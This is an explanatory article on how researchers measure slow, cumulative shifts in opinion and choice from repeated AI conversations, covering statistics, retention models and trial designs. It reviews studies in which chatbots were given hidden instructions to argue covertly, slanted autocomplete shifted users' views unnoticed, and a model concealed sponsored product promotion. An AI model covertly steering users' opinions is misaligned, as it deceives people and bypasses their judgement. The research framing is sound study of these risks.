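# Measuring slow, cumulative shifts in opinion and choice caused by repeated AI conversations

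## What slow influence from AI conversations means

Slow influence from AI conversations is a change in people's opinions or choices that builds up over weeks or months of using an AI system, in steps too small to notice in any one conversation. Researchers look for it with field experiments in which they randomly assign people to different AI systems, let them carry on with their ordinary work and lives, and then compare the groups' opinions and decisions.

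Suppose an employee in a purchasing department uses an AI assistant every working day for a year. She has it draft e-mails and summarise reports, and occasionally asks it about one of the company's suppliers. By December she thinks better of that supplier than she did in January. The assistant changed her view only if she would now think differently of the supplier had she spent the same year, with the same colleagues, deliveries and news, without the assistant. Nobody can observe the view she would have held, so researchers have to find a stand-in for it.

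Her view of the supplier is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable judgement that a person can report on a scale. Renewing the supplier's contract is a choice, an act that takes one option and leaves others. Either can change without the other. Her attitude might become slightly more favourable without changing any decision. Or the assistant might list three suppliers whenever she asks for candidates and leave out a fourth, in which case her choices change while her opinion of the fourth stays the same.

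If the assistant affected her during this kind of work, that is ambient influence, which comes with ordinary use of an AI system, without a conversation recognisably meant to persuade. In overt persuasion, the AI openly argues for a position. The distinction depends on what the user can recognise, regardless of what anyone intended. A slant that no one at the developer knows about is ambient, and so is one that someone planted on purpose, as long as the conversation does not look like an attempt to change the user's mind.

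Ambient influence also fits badly into the older distinction between persuasion and manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that step by deceiving them. A summary of a strike that opens with the workers' grievances offers the reader no argument to reject, and every statement in it may be true.

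Most of the evidence so far concerns overt persuasion, which AI systems do well. In June, the UK AI Security Institute released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across nearly 20,000 conversations, the models moved people's views about 5 points further than the human experts did, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). How far these results apply to the purchasing employee, who never asked for an argument, is a separate question.

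### How a comparison between groups works

Researchers cannot observe the views users would have held without the assistant, so they usually estimate them from a control group of similar people who do not get it. Random assignment makes the similarity credible. If a lottery decides who gets the assistant, the two groups will be roughly alike in enthusiasm for technology, seniority, political views and everything else that might matter, including traits nobody recorded.

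Suppose a firm randomly gives the assistant to 100 of 200 employees. Six months later, all 200 rate a supplier from 0 to 100. The assistant group averages 62 and the control group averages 60, so the average effect is 2 points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments on British political issues, defines the effect the same way, as the treatment group's mean opinion after the conversation minus the mean opinion of a group that had no persuasive conversation.

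Whether 2 points is a large effect depends on how much people's ratings already differ. The standard deviation (SD) measures this. It is roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. If the ratings have an SD of 20 points, the effect is 2/20, or 0.1 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would move an employee from the middle of her colleagues past about 4 in every 100 of them. Expressing effects in SDs also lets researchers compare results from a 100-point scale with results from a 5-point scale.

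Random assignment can still produce uneven groups. Perhaps a few more people who already liked the supplier landed in the assistant group. A 95% confidence interval shows how much such chance differences could affect the result. Researchers calculate this range by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. In the example, it runs from about −3.5 to +7.5 points, so the data fit a modest harm to the supplier's reputation as well as a sizeable benefit. With 2,000 people in each group, the same 2-point difference would have an interval of about 0.8 to 3.2 points. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant when the interval excludes zero, as this one does.

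The average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. A mean shift of 2 points could come from everyone moving 2 points, or from one person in ten moving 20 while the rest don't move. So even with a perfect trial, the firm would learn how the assistant affected its employees as a group, but not how it affected the purchasing employee in particular.

### Influence that nobody intends

AI conversations may influence opinions even when nobody intends it, because every summary selects and orders its material, and a model's training can tilt that selection in a consistent direction. The best direct test is *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read about two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, and the student protests of 1968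 that led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments. One group read Wikipedia's text. A second read summaries that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote when asked only to act as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read summaries that the researchers had asked the model to write with a liberal or a conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

After each text, the readers gave their opinions on related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged the scores across the two events.

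| What people read | Average opinion (1–5) | Difference from Wikipedia, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default row matters most for ambient influence because nobody had asked for a slant. The default summaries produced half the effect of the deliberately liberal text, but the evidence for that effect is weak. If the four groups were about equal in size, with 478 readers each, the arithmetic from the supplier example gives an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.27 SD, which barely excludes zero. When Shu and colleagues split the readers by ideology, the default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives. Smaller groups give wider intervals, so that alone would not be surprising, but the researchers' additional Bayesian analysis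 found moderate support for no effect in each group, which fits poorly with the overall result.

Wikipedia also has its own selection of facts, so the 0.14 SD is a gap between two sources and not a distance from neutrality. Two events are also a small sample. In supplementary analyses, GPT-4o's default accounts of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, leaned the same way, and the lean remained when the model was given a plainer instruction. The slant in the text therefore seems fairly general, but it is unclear how general the effect on readers is.

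Personalisation is another route to slow influence. Just before the 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy had 160 ChatGPT users in five US states put election questions through their own accounts, with the product's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Preliminary results in CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) show that answers with memory on leaned 0.10 SD further towards the user's own party. The SD here describes the spread of answers, not of people's attitudes. Two AI models judged the answers and found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 responses to requests for voting advice. The lean seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The audit did not test whether anyone's mind changed, and a study that did could miss such a change by looking only at the average. If an assistant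 nudges Democrats one way and Republicans the other, the average effect on a left–right scale can be zero while the two groups drift apart.

An assistant that suggests the next words as a person writes can also shape how she states her own opinion, even if she only reads the suggestions. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student, asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. An assistant with a slant in either direction doubled the chance that a participant's paragraph would take its side, and it made participants more likely to report the same opinion afterwards. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University who worked on the project, said that co-writing does not feel like being persuaded.

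Jakesch, Naaman and others took this further in a larger study (*Science Advances*, March 2026), with Sterling Williams-Ceci as lead author. Its roughly 2,500 participants wrote about contested public issues. In the first experiment, with 1,485 people, some received live autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, some saw a fixed list of the AI's arguments, and a control group wrote unaided (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The researchers made the AI lean left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for people with felony convictions (UNN, *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*). Attitudes moved towards the AI's position whether it leaned left or right, so a general drift to the left or right among participants cannot explain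 the result.

Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that live suggestions shifted people's opinions more than the fixed list did. This suggests that writing with the assistant contributes to the shift, beyond the effect of reading its suggestions. Most participants did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had moved, and Naaman told Scientific American that warnings before or after the task made no difference.

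The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, an aggregator's summary, reports a shift of roughly 0.5 points on a 1–5 scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If answers to such questions have an SD of about one point, that would be half an SD, several times the effect of the default history summaries. The figure needs checking against the journal article before anyone relies on it. The slant was also deliberate and present whenever a participant wrote on the topic. The experiment shows that people can absorb a strong bias from a writing tool without noticing it, but not that the tools the purchasing employee uses are that biased.

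### Will the small effects grow?

Daniel Karell, a Yale sociologist and co-author of the history study, calls the effects modest in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, but says they "could compound if somebody frequently engages with chatbots for factual information." *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, from December 2024, offers some laboratory evidence that repetition matters. Participants judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased algorithm's answer, and could then revise their own. They changed their answer on about 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them, against 0.3% where it agreed, and over time their own judgements took on its bias. But few people have a settled opinion about a grid of faces, and views on the death penalty, or on a supplier they have dealt with for years,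 are likely to be harder to shift.

Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, concludes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk AI poses to democracies". He found that eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. His reasoning draws on a model of persuasion that Chen, Kalla and colleagues used in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), in which a person must first receive a message and then accept it. Participants in a survey experiment receive the message because they have agreed to read what the researchers show them. Outside the survey, people can ignore the topic, ask about something else or close the window.

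This objection also applies to the history study. Its participants read about the Seattle General Strike because the researchers assigned it, and a typical user might go years without asking an assistant about labour history. Karell's compounding requires the same subject, or at least the same underlying slant, to come up repeatedly, and each encounter's effect to last until the next. It is therefore more likely for someone who asks about a supplier every week than for someone who asks once.

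Tadepalli thinks real-world evidence has already settled the question, since there is no sign of the mass persuasion that laboratory results would suggest. This is a reasonable argument against dramatic predictions about overt persuasion, but a much weaker one against slow ambient influence. A shift of 0.1 SD across a whole workforce or electorate would be hard to notice, and without a comparison group nobody would know to attribute it to AI.

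In a long enough trial, the gap between people with different AI use should widen over the months if Karell is right. If Kalla is right, it should stay close to zero, well below the effects found in single-sitting experiments.

### Why before-and-after surveys cannot decide

A cheaper plan would be to survey the purchasing employee in January and again in December. Suppose her rating of the supplier rises from 60 to 70. The supplier may have started delivering on time, or a colleague she trusts may have praised it. Her first rating may also have been unusually low because a shipment went missing that day. People's answers vary from week to week even when nothing has changed their minds. The ten-point rise could combine all of these effects with any influence from the AI conversations, and surveying one person can't separate them.

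An unchanged rating doesn't rule out influence either. Suppose she answers 60 both times, but the supplier's service gets worse between the surveys and the ratings of colleagues without the assistant fall to 50. The assistant may have kept her rating ten points higher than it would otherwise have been.

Surveying the whole firm evens out individual moods and missing shipments, but not events that reach everybody at once, such as a price rise, a new head of purchasing or a scandal in the news. These events shift the firm's average however many people fill in the form, because they move everyone's answers together.

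The assistant may not stay the same between the two surveys either. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports preliminary results from the Princeton team's repeat audit, run with 167 users about a week after the midterms. Before the vote, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information; afterwards none did. ChatGPT now named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576. The questions were now in the past tense, which may explain some of the change. Even so, a year of using the assistant can include several quite different treatments, and a January-to-December comparison can't separate their effects.

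Comparing the firm with a second one that has no assistant would show whether an industry-wide price rise had moved opinion at both. But the two firms also differ in their managers, their contracts and the kind of people they hire, and with only one firm on each side, any of those differences could produce the gap in opinion between them.

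## How small shifts add up or fade

Even with a good control group, researchers have to decide when to measure, and the best time depends on how the effects of separate conversations combine. The assistant might slightly shift the purchasing employee's view of a supplier every week. If each shift fades before the next, her view after a year will be about the same as after a week. If part of each shift lasts, they can add up to a large change over the year.

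### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose each week of conversations raises her rating of the supplier by an amount d, and a share r of any shift she already has survives until the following week. After one week the total shift is d. After two weeks it is d + rd, because the old shift has partly faded and a new one has arrived. After n weeks it is

d + rd + r²d + … + rⁿ⁻¹d = d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

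Because r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as the weeks pass, and the total approaches a ceiling of d/(1 − r). At the ceiling, she loses as much each week through fading as she gains from new conversations.

Researchers can estimate r by surveying people again some time after a single conversation to measure retention, the share of the attitude change that remains. Suppose retention is 40% after a month (about 4.3 weeks) and the same proportion of what remains fades each week. Then r is 0.4 to the power 1/4.3, or about 0.81. The total is about 4.3d after eight weeks and never exceeds about 5.2d. If d is 0.2 points on the 0–100 rating scale, or 0.01 SD, her rating is higher than it would have been without the assistant by 0.2 points after one week, 0.36 after two, 0.49 after three and 0.86 after eight, and the difference never gets much above 1 point.

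Retention of 40% after a month could also mean that 40% of each shift is permanent and the rest disappears within a week. After eight weeks, the seven earlier shifts have each left 0.4d and the latest is still whole, so the total is 7 × 0.4d + d = 3.8d, or 0.76 points. But in this case the total has no upper limit, and after a year it is 51 × 0.4d + d, or about 21d, which raises her rating by more than 4 points.

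An eight-week study would barely distinguish steady fading from a permanent share. The totals differ by 0.1 points by then, and even with 2,000 people in each group, the confidence interval extends about 1.2 points either side of the estimate. A second follow-up two months after the single conversation would distinguish them much better, because steady fading leaves 16% of the shift (40% of 40%), while a permanent share leaves 40%.

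All these numbers are illustrations. Nobody has measured d for an office assistant, and real fading need not follow either pattern.

### What remains after one month and after ten

The 40% is close to what researchers have found for overt persuasion. In the first experiment of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% of the immediate effect of participants' first chat with GPT-4o remained after a month, as did 42% of the immediate effect of their second.

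*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) points to a slightly lower figure. In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments. If that share holds for both groups, the remaining shifts were about 1.3 and 0.8 points. Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature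 Asia, 2025).

One-month figures don't show whether an effect is fading steadily or will partly last. A more informative follow-up, the longest so far, came in September 2026. It resurveyed people from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which AI and human persuaders had tried to change participants' political attitudes. About two-thirds of them, 2,782 people, rated the same issues again 5 to 10 months after the conversation, with a median of 10. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so 14% remained.

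If 40% of a shift survives each month, only 1% is left after five months and practically nothing after ten. If 40% is permanent, the effect should still be about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect, 0.4 to 3.3 points, excludes both. This is only a rough test, because the 40% comes from a different study, with other issues and mostly other models, and the researchers did not preregister the follow-up. A mixture fits better, in which most of a shift fades over weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

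As a third example, suppose 14% of each shift is permanent and the other 86% fades steadily, so that 40% of the whole shift remains after a month.

| How each weekly shift fades | Left after 1 month | Left after 2 months | Total after 8 weeks | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily | 40% | 16% | 4.3d | 5.2d |
| 40% permanent, rest gone in a week | 40% | 40% | 3.8d | 21d |
| 14% permanent, rest fades steadily | 40% | 22% | 4.3d | 11d |

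The mixture and steady fading give the same total after eight weeks, but the mixture gives twice as much after a year. The small lasting share (14%) therefore matters more in the long run than the large share that disappears in the first month, even though it is much harder to measure. Nobody knows whether the 14% is permanent, because it may be fading too slowly for one late survey to show.

Effects on choices may not last as long. In the same project, an AI fundraiser raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with a non-political conversation. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and found no detectable effect on how much they donated. But the second donation was a new decision, and some participants may have felt they had already given.

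The only other evidence beyond two months is from a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), and is weaker than the abstract suggests. Sheen had GPT-3.5 argue to participants for about four minutes that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, while a control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. Sheen asked everyone the same question again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. By week eighteen, 350 of the original 632 participants were left.

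Sheen concludes that the change persisted for eighteen weeks, because people who had talked to the chatbot still rated kidney markets higher than before the conversation (4.27 against 3.95 on a nine-point scale). But this before-and-after comparison leaves out the control group, whose average fell by 0.04 over the same period. The difference between the groups was therefore 0.36 points at eighteen weeks, and it was no longer statistically significant at either seven or eighteen weeks. Its 95% interval at eighteen weeks, calculated from the reported test, runs from about −0.1 to +0.9. The chatbot groups had risen by a little under 0.6 points on the first day, so the data are consistent with anything from complete fading to none.

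### Why two-week results look so different

Two studies with shorter follow-ups found almost no fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for a stricter view if they had rated it below.

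The 47 people who came back two weeks later had kept their new ratings, but comparison with the control condition suggests that the effect had not grown, although Teng and colleagues describe it as having strengthened. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 just after it and 6.81 two weeks later. In the neutral control cases, it went from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Both averages therefore fell by 0.17 points between the conversation and the follow-up. Where the chatbot had argued for stricter judgements, the further rise was not statistically significant.

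Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way anyway when someone answers a second time, which could explain the shift. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out.

A larger experiment with 400 people, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), used an AI-guided conversation to make participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. After 14 days, the effect was 0.41 SD, or 102% of the immediate effect. However, the confidence interval for the change between the two measurements includes a loss of about half the effect. An effect that faded steadily to 40% of its original size over a month would still be at about 65% after two weeks, which is within that range. The result is therefore as compatible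 with the fading found in longer studies as it is with a permanent effect. The moral-values study had only 47 people at follow-up, so it probably can't rule out fading either.

### Some effects disappear within days or minutes

Shifts in feelings towards a group seem to fade faster than shifts in opinion about a policy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) gave 1,104 Democrats a five-minute conversation with a chatbot that either answered as a typical Republican or discussed cats and dogs. The Republican chatbot raised their warmth towards Republicans by 9.75 points on a 0–100 scale. When 924 of them returned a week later, the difference between the groups was 1.03 points, which was not significantly different from zero in the preregistered test.

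Many participants had rated their warmth at or near zero, which breaks an assumption of that test. When the researchers compared people's ranks instead of their average scores, about 21% of the effect remained, and this time it was statistically significant. An exploratory analysis that added people from an earlier experiment also found a small remaining effect, of 0.12 SD. Some of the warmth may well remain after a week, but most of it has gone.

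Weekly conversations of this kind could still matter, depending on how their effects fade. If 21% of the remaining effect survives each week, the total never exceeds about 1.3d, little more than the effect of one conversation. If 21% of each conversation's effect is permanent, the total after a year is nearly 12d. A one-week follow-up can't distinguish between these two cases.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found an effect that faded within a half-hour session. Their 200 American participants wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. Before advising on the second of three dilemmas, most participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything. A control group read a fixed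 AI-written summary of the considerations.

After the AI conversation, participants gave more weight to values such as personal success, relative to values such as caring for others. Compared with the control group, the shift was 0.37 to 0.51 SD, depending on the model. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the average differences had almost disappeared. With only 50 people in each condition, however, the data are also consistent with a modest remaining shift. Participants who had talked to an AI also differed less from one another than the control group did in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but this was not clear until the third dilemma.

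Of all the follow-ups, this one comes closest to ambient influence. The models had no position to argue for, yet they shifted people's views by an amount that would count as large in most studies of political persuasion. The shift then vanished, which is some reason to doubt that such effects build up. But participants were answering about a new dilemma at follow-up, so the conversation may have affected only how they saw the original one, and the effect might return when they next thought about it.

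A temporary shift can also have lasting consequences if someone makes a decision before it fades. Suppose the purchasing employee discusses a contract with her assistant and renews it ten minutes later. Her priorities may be back to normal by lunchtime, but the contract runs for another two years. Over many decisions, short-lived shifts could change the firm's choices without showing up in a survey of attitudes.

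Several of the models in these studies are now old. Sheen's study used GPT-3.5 and the one-month political follow-up used GPT-4o, both generations behind current systems, and the election chatbots date from 2024. Newer models may produce a larger d, but it is less clear that they change retention. In the ten-month follow-up, the AI was initially far more persuasive than the human persuaders, and it kept 14% of its effect while they kept 5% of theirs. The human figure is too imprecise to show that the AI retains a larger share of its effect.

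### When the weekly shift itself changes

Retention after one conversation does not show how the effects of repeated conversations combine. In the model, the fortieth conversation works like the first, but none of these follow-ups tested that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or compound it. Repetition might also change r. Sheen cites older persuasion research in which hearing a message repeatedly made the resulting attitudes last longer. Researchers need a trial with repeated conversations, such as Kalla's eight-week trial of covert argument, to observe the combined effect directly.

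Over time, d could change in at least three ways. There is little direct evidence on any of them for AI, so the numbers here are again illustrations.

Habituation means that people respond less as they get used to something. The purchasing employee might read a favourable description of the supplier carefully the first few times and skim it after that. Suppose each week's shift is 10% smaller than the one before, and existing shifts fade steadily with r at 0.81. The total rises to about 2.8d around week seven, falls to 0.7d after six months, and is almost zero after a year. A trial that measured opinions only at the end of the year would find nothing, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the assistant had never influenced anyone. Measuring early and often could detect the shift before it fades.

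Trust may grow instead. If the assistant is usually right about delivery dates and tax rules, she may start to accept its descriptions of suppliers without checking them. Suppose the weekly shift gradually doubles over the year. The total is then about 4.7d after eight weeks, close to the 4.3d from a constant weekly shift, but about 10d after a year. Early measurements are misleading in this case, so researchers need a long trial. Starting people at different dates can help researchers estimate this growth.

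Resistance would make the effect change less regularly over time. She might notice after three months that the assistant always mentions the same supplier first, and start to discount its advice or even turn against the supplier. The effect would then fall suddenly and could change sign. Since different people would notice at different times, the group average might show only a slow decline. Frequent measurements of the same people would show the individual drops, and asking whether they had noticed a slant would help to explain them. So far there is little sign that people discount arguments just because they come from an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But being told that a message came from an AI is different from discovering, after months of use, that a trusted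 assistant has been biased.

Even a year-long trial can leave the cause of a rising effect unclear. If trust grows and shifts fade steadily, the effect reaches about 10d after a year. If the weekly shift is constant and 14% of it is permanent, the effect reaches about 11d. Researchers can tell these cases apart by surveying people again a month after they stop using the AI, when about 4d would remain in the first case and more than 8d in the second.

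## Randomising individuals to different AI use

To observe the combined effect of many conversations, researchers have to decide how the groups should differ. The purchasing employee's firm could give half its staff an assistant with a deliberate slant, take the assistant away from half, or encourage half to use it more. Each trial would measure a different effect on her view of the supplier, so a small effect in one is compatible with a large effect in another.

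### Choosing what differs between the groups

Suppose researchers give every employee an assistant and, for a random half, add a hidden instruction to describe one supplier favourably. Both groups save the same time and get the same help with e-mails, so apart from chance, any difference between their average opinions must come from the content of the answers. But this comparison does not measure the influence of the unmodified assistant. If that assistant has an unintended lean, like GPT-4o's in the history summaries, both groups receive it, and it cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other.

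Researchers can measure the total effect of using an assistant by comparing people who have one with a group that has no AI. This effect combines the slant of the answers with everything else the assistant changes. For example, an employee might now ask the assistant instead of a colleague who dislikes a supplier. Her rating of the supplier may rise because she hears fewer complaints, even if the assistant's answers are balanced. A firm deciding whether to buy the assistant would want to know the total effect, but it would be of little help to a developer trying to remove a bias from the answers.

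Keeping a group away from AI is also difficult. Few office workers would give it up for a year, and people who never open a chatbot still come across its output. CITP Blog's report on the pre-election audit cites a figure that 65% of Americans say they at least sometimes see AI-generated summaries in search engines. Researchers can instead compare more use with less, for example by paying one group to stop for two weeks and another for a day. This measures the effect of that difference in use, but not the effect of any influence that even light users receive in full.

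An encouragement design interferes least with participants' lives. Researchers offer a random half of them a free subscription, a training session or a weekly reminder, and everyone remains free to use AI as much or as little as they like. This suits a trial that runs for many months, because nobody has to give anything up. But some people ignore the encouragement and others use AI without it, which reduces the difference in AI use between the two groups.

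### When people do not use the AI as assigned

Suppose the firm randomly offers the assistant to 1,000 of its 2,000 employees. Six months later, 60% of those offered it use it, and 10% of the others have found an assistant of their own. The invented figures below divide the staff by how they would act with and without the offer. Researchers could never observe this division directly, because they see each employee in only one group.

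| Kind of employee | Share of staff | Average rating of supplier with the offer | Average rating without the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an assistant either way | 10% | 70 | 70 |
| Uses one only if offered | 50% | 62 | 60 |
| Never uses one | 40% | 55 | 55 |
| Everyone | 100% | 60 | 59 |

The assistant raises the supplier's rating by 2 points among employees who use it only because of the offer. Simply comparing users with non-users would show a much larger difference. Among employees who received the offer, users rate the supplier 63.3 on average and non-users rate it 55, a gap of 8.3 points. Most of that gap exists because people who take up the assistant would like the supplier more even without using it.

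The intention-to-treat effect avoids this mistake by comparing the groups as the lottery formed them, whether or not people used the AI as assigned. Here it is 60 − 59 = 1 point. It measures how the firm's offer changes opinion across the workforce. It understates the assistant's effect on people who accept the offer, because 40% of the staff ignored the offer and 10% would have used an assistant anyway.

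To get from one to the other, researchers divide by the change in use that the offer caused:

effect among people whose use the offer changed = intention-to-treat effect / (share using AI with the offer − share using AI without it) = 1 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 2 points.

The division is valid only if the offer affects opinions solely through use of the assistant. Suppose the offer e-mail also mentions that the supplier helped to pay for the pilot, and this raises every recipient's rating by half a point. The intention-to-treat effect becomes 1.5 points, and dividing by 0.5 gives 3 points, although the assistant's true effect is still 2. The lower the take-up, the more the division magnifies such an error. The calculation also assumes that the offer does not discourage anyone from using an assistant they would otherwise have used.

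Even when these assumptions hold, the 2-point effect applies only to the half of the staff whose behaviour the offer changed. Enthusiasts who would use an assistant with or without the offer may be more or less open to influence, but this trial can't measure the effect on them. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share of staff whose behaviour changed also adds no information. If ratings have an SD of 20 points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to +2.75 points for the intention-to-treat effect and from −1.5 to +5.5 for the scaled effect, which is exactly twice as wide. If the offer changed the behaviour of only a quarter of the staff, the firm would need four times as many employees to estimate the scaled effect equally well.

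### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla compared an altered chatbot with an unmodified one in the largest trial of slow political influence so far. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, all using a chatbot he had built for the study. In the covert group, the chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject naturally came up. The control group used the unmodified chatbot. The overt group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

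The 0.034 SD shift from eight weeks of covert argument corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, and the 0.36 SD shift from the overt conversation corresponds to 21 points. The chatbot always argued against the participant's side, so 1 point means that about one more person in a hundred ended up on the side they had initially opposed. A company that wanted to move a whole country would push everyone in the same direction. If the public were evenly split, half the users would already agree with the chatbot, so the same influence would change the national balance by about half a point.

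The paper's abstract gives these averages without confidence intervals, dropout figures or a count of how often the policy came up, but the size of the trial allows a rough estimate of the interval. With three equal groups and no dropout, each would have about 1,053 people, and a plain comparison of final attitudes would put the covert effect between −0.05 and 0.12 SD. Adjusting for each person's initial attitude could narrow this range by perhaps a third to a half. The data are therefore probably compatible with no effect, but they rule out an effect near 0.36 SD.

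The small effect of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, averaged over everyone in the covert group, including people who spent the eight weeks using the altered chatbot only to plan meals and fix spreadsheets. Its meaning therefore depends on how many people in that group ever encountered an argument from the chatbot. The scaling from the office example applies here, with "raised the policy" in place of "used the assistant".

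| Share of the covert group who raised the policy | Average effect among those people |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 20% | 0.17 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

The scaling assumes that the alteration did not influence people who never raised the policy. That assumption is unusually safe in this trial because, if the chatbot worked as designed, those people had the same experience with either version. If 10% of people raised the policy, covert argument would be about as strong as an overt conversation for those who encountered it, and the whole difference between 0.034 and 0.36 would come from how few people did. If everyone raised it, people would have resisted or overlooked repeated arguments for two months.

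Kalla wants to know how much danger a secretly slanted chatbot poses to a democracy, and the unscaled 0.034 SD is the right number for that question. But the purchasing employee asks about her supplier every week, so her exposure is closer to the top row of the table than the bottom. If the true share in Kalla's trial was 10%, she could take little reassurance from his result.

Elections may also be less like meal planning than his conclusion suggests. CITP Blog cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election-related information, depending on how the question was worded. Even 8% is millions of people who raise politics with a chatbot on their own. They may still not raise one particular economic policy, and a chatbot with instructions about only that policy would have no chance to argue about it. Someone running a real campaign could instead give the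 chatbot a general lean across all political subjects.

#### Was the covert argument itself weaker?

The covert and overt conversations differed in more than frequency. To stay hidden, the chatbot had to fit its case into an answer about something else, and evidence on whether this weakens persuasion is mixed. In the shopping experiment of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 61% of participants picked a sponsored product when the chatbot could promote it however it liked. This fell to 40.7% when the researchers told the chatbot to conceal that it was trying to persuade. When the products were openly labelled as sponsored and participants were warned beforehand, 55.5% chose one, which was not a statistically significant difference from 61%.

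*Just the Facts* (2026) studied how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. An AI with no instruction to persuade, which could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one instructed to persuade. Replies roughly half as long also worked about as well. The only version that did clearly worse was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

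The two results are compatible if a chatbot persuades less when hiding its aim also keeps it from making its case. In the conspiracy study, even the short conversations contained almost 600 words from the AI, all about the belief in question. Kalla's chatbot may have had room for only a sentence or two of argument, for example when someone asked how a proposed tax would affect their household budget. Researchers could settle this with transcripts by counting how many arguments people read, then comparing the attitudes of people who read many with those of similar people in the control group who raised the policy equally often.

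Timing also exaggerates the contrast. Participants had the overt conversation after the period with the unmodified chatbot, so its effect was probably fairly fresh when they answered, while part of any covert effect from the early weeks had already faded. If the overt effect faded as fast as the effects in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD within a month, which is four times the covert effect instead of ten. Fading can therefore explain a good part of the gap but not all of it.

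#### Would a year have been different?

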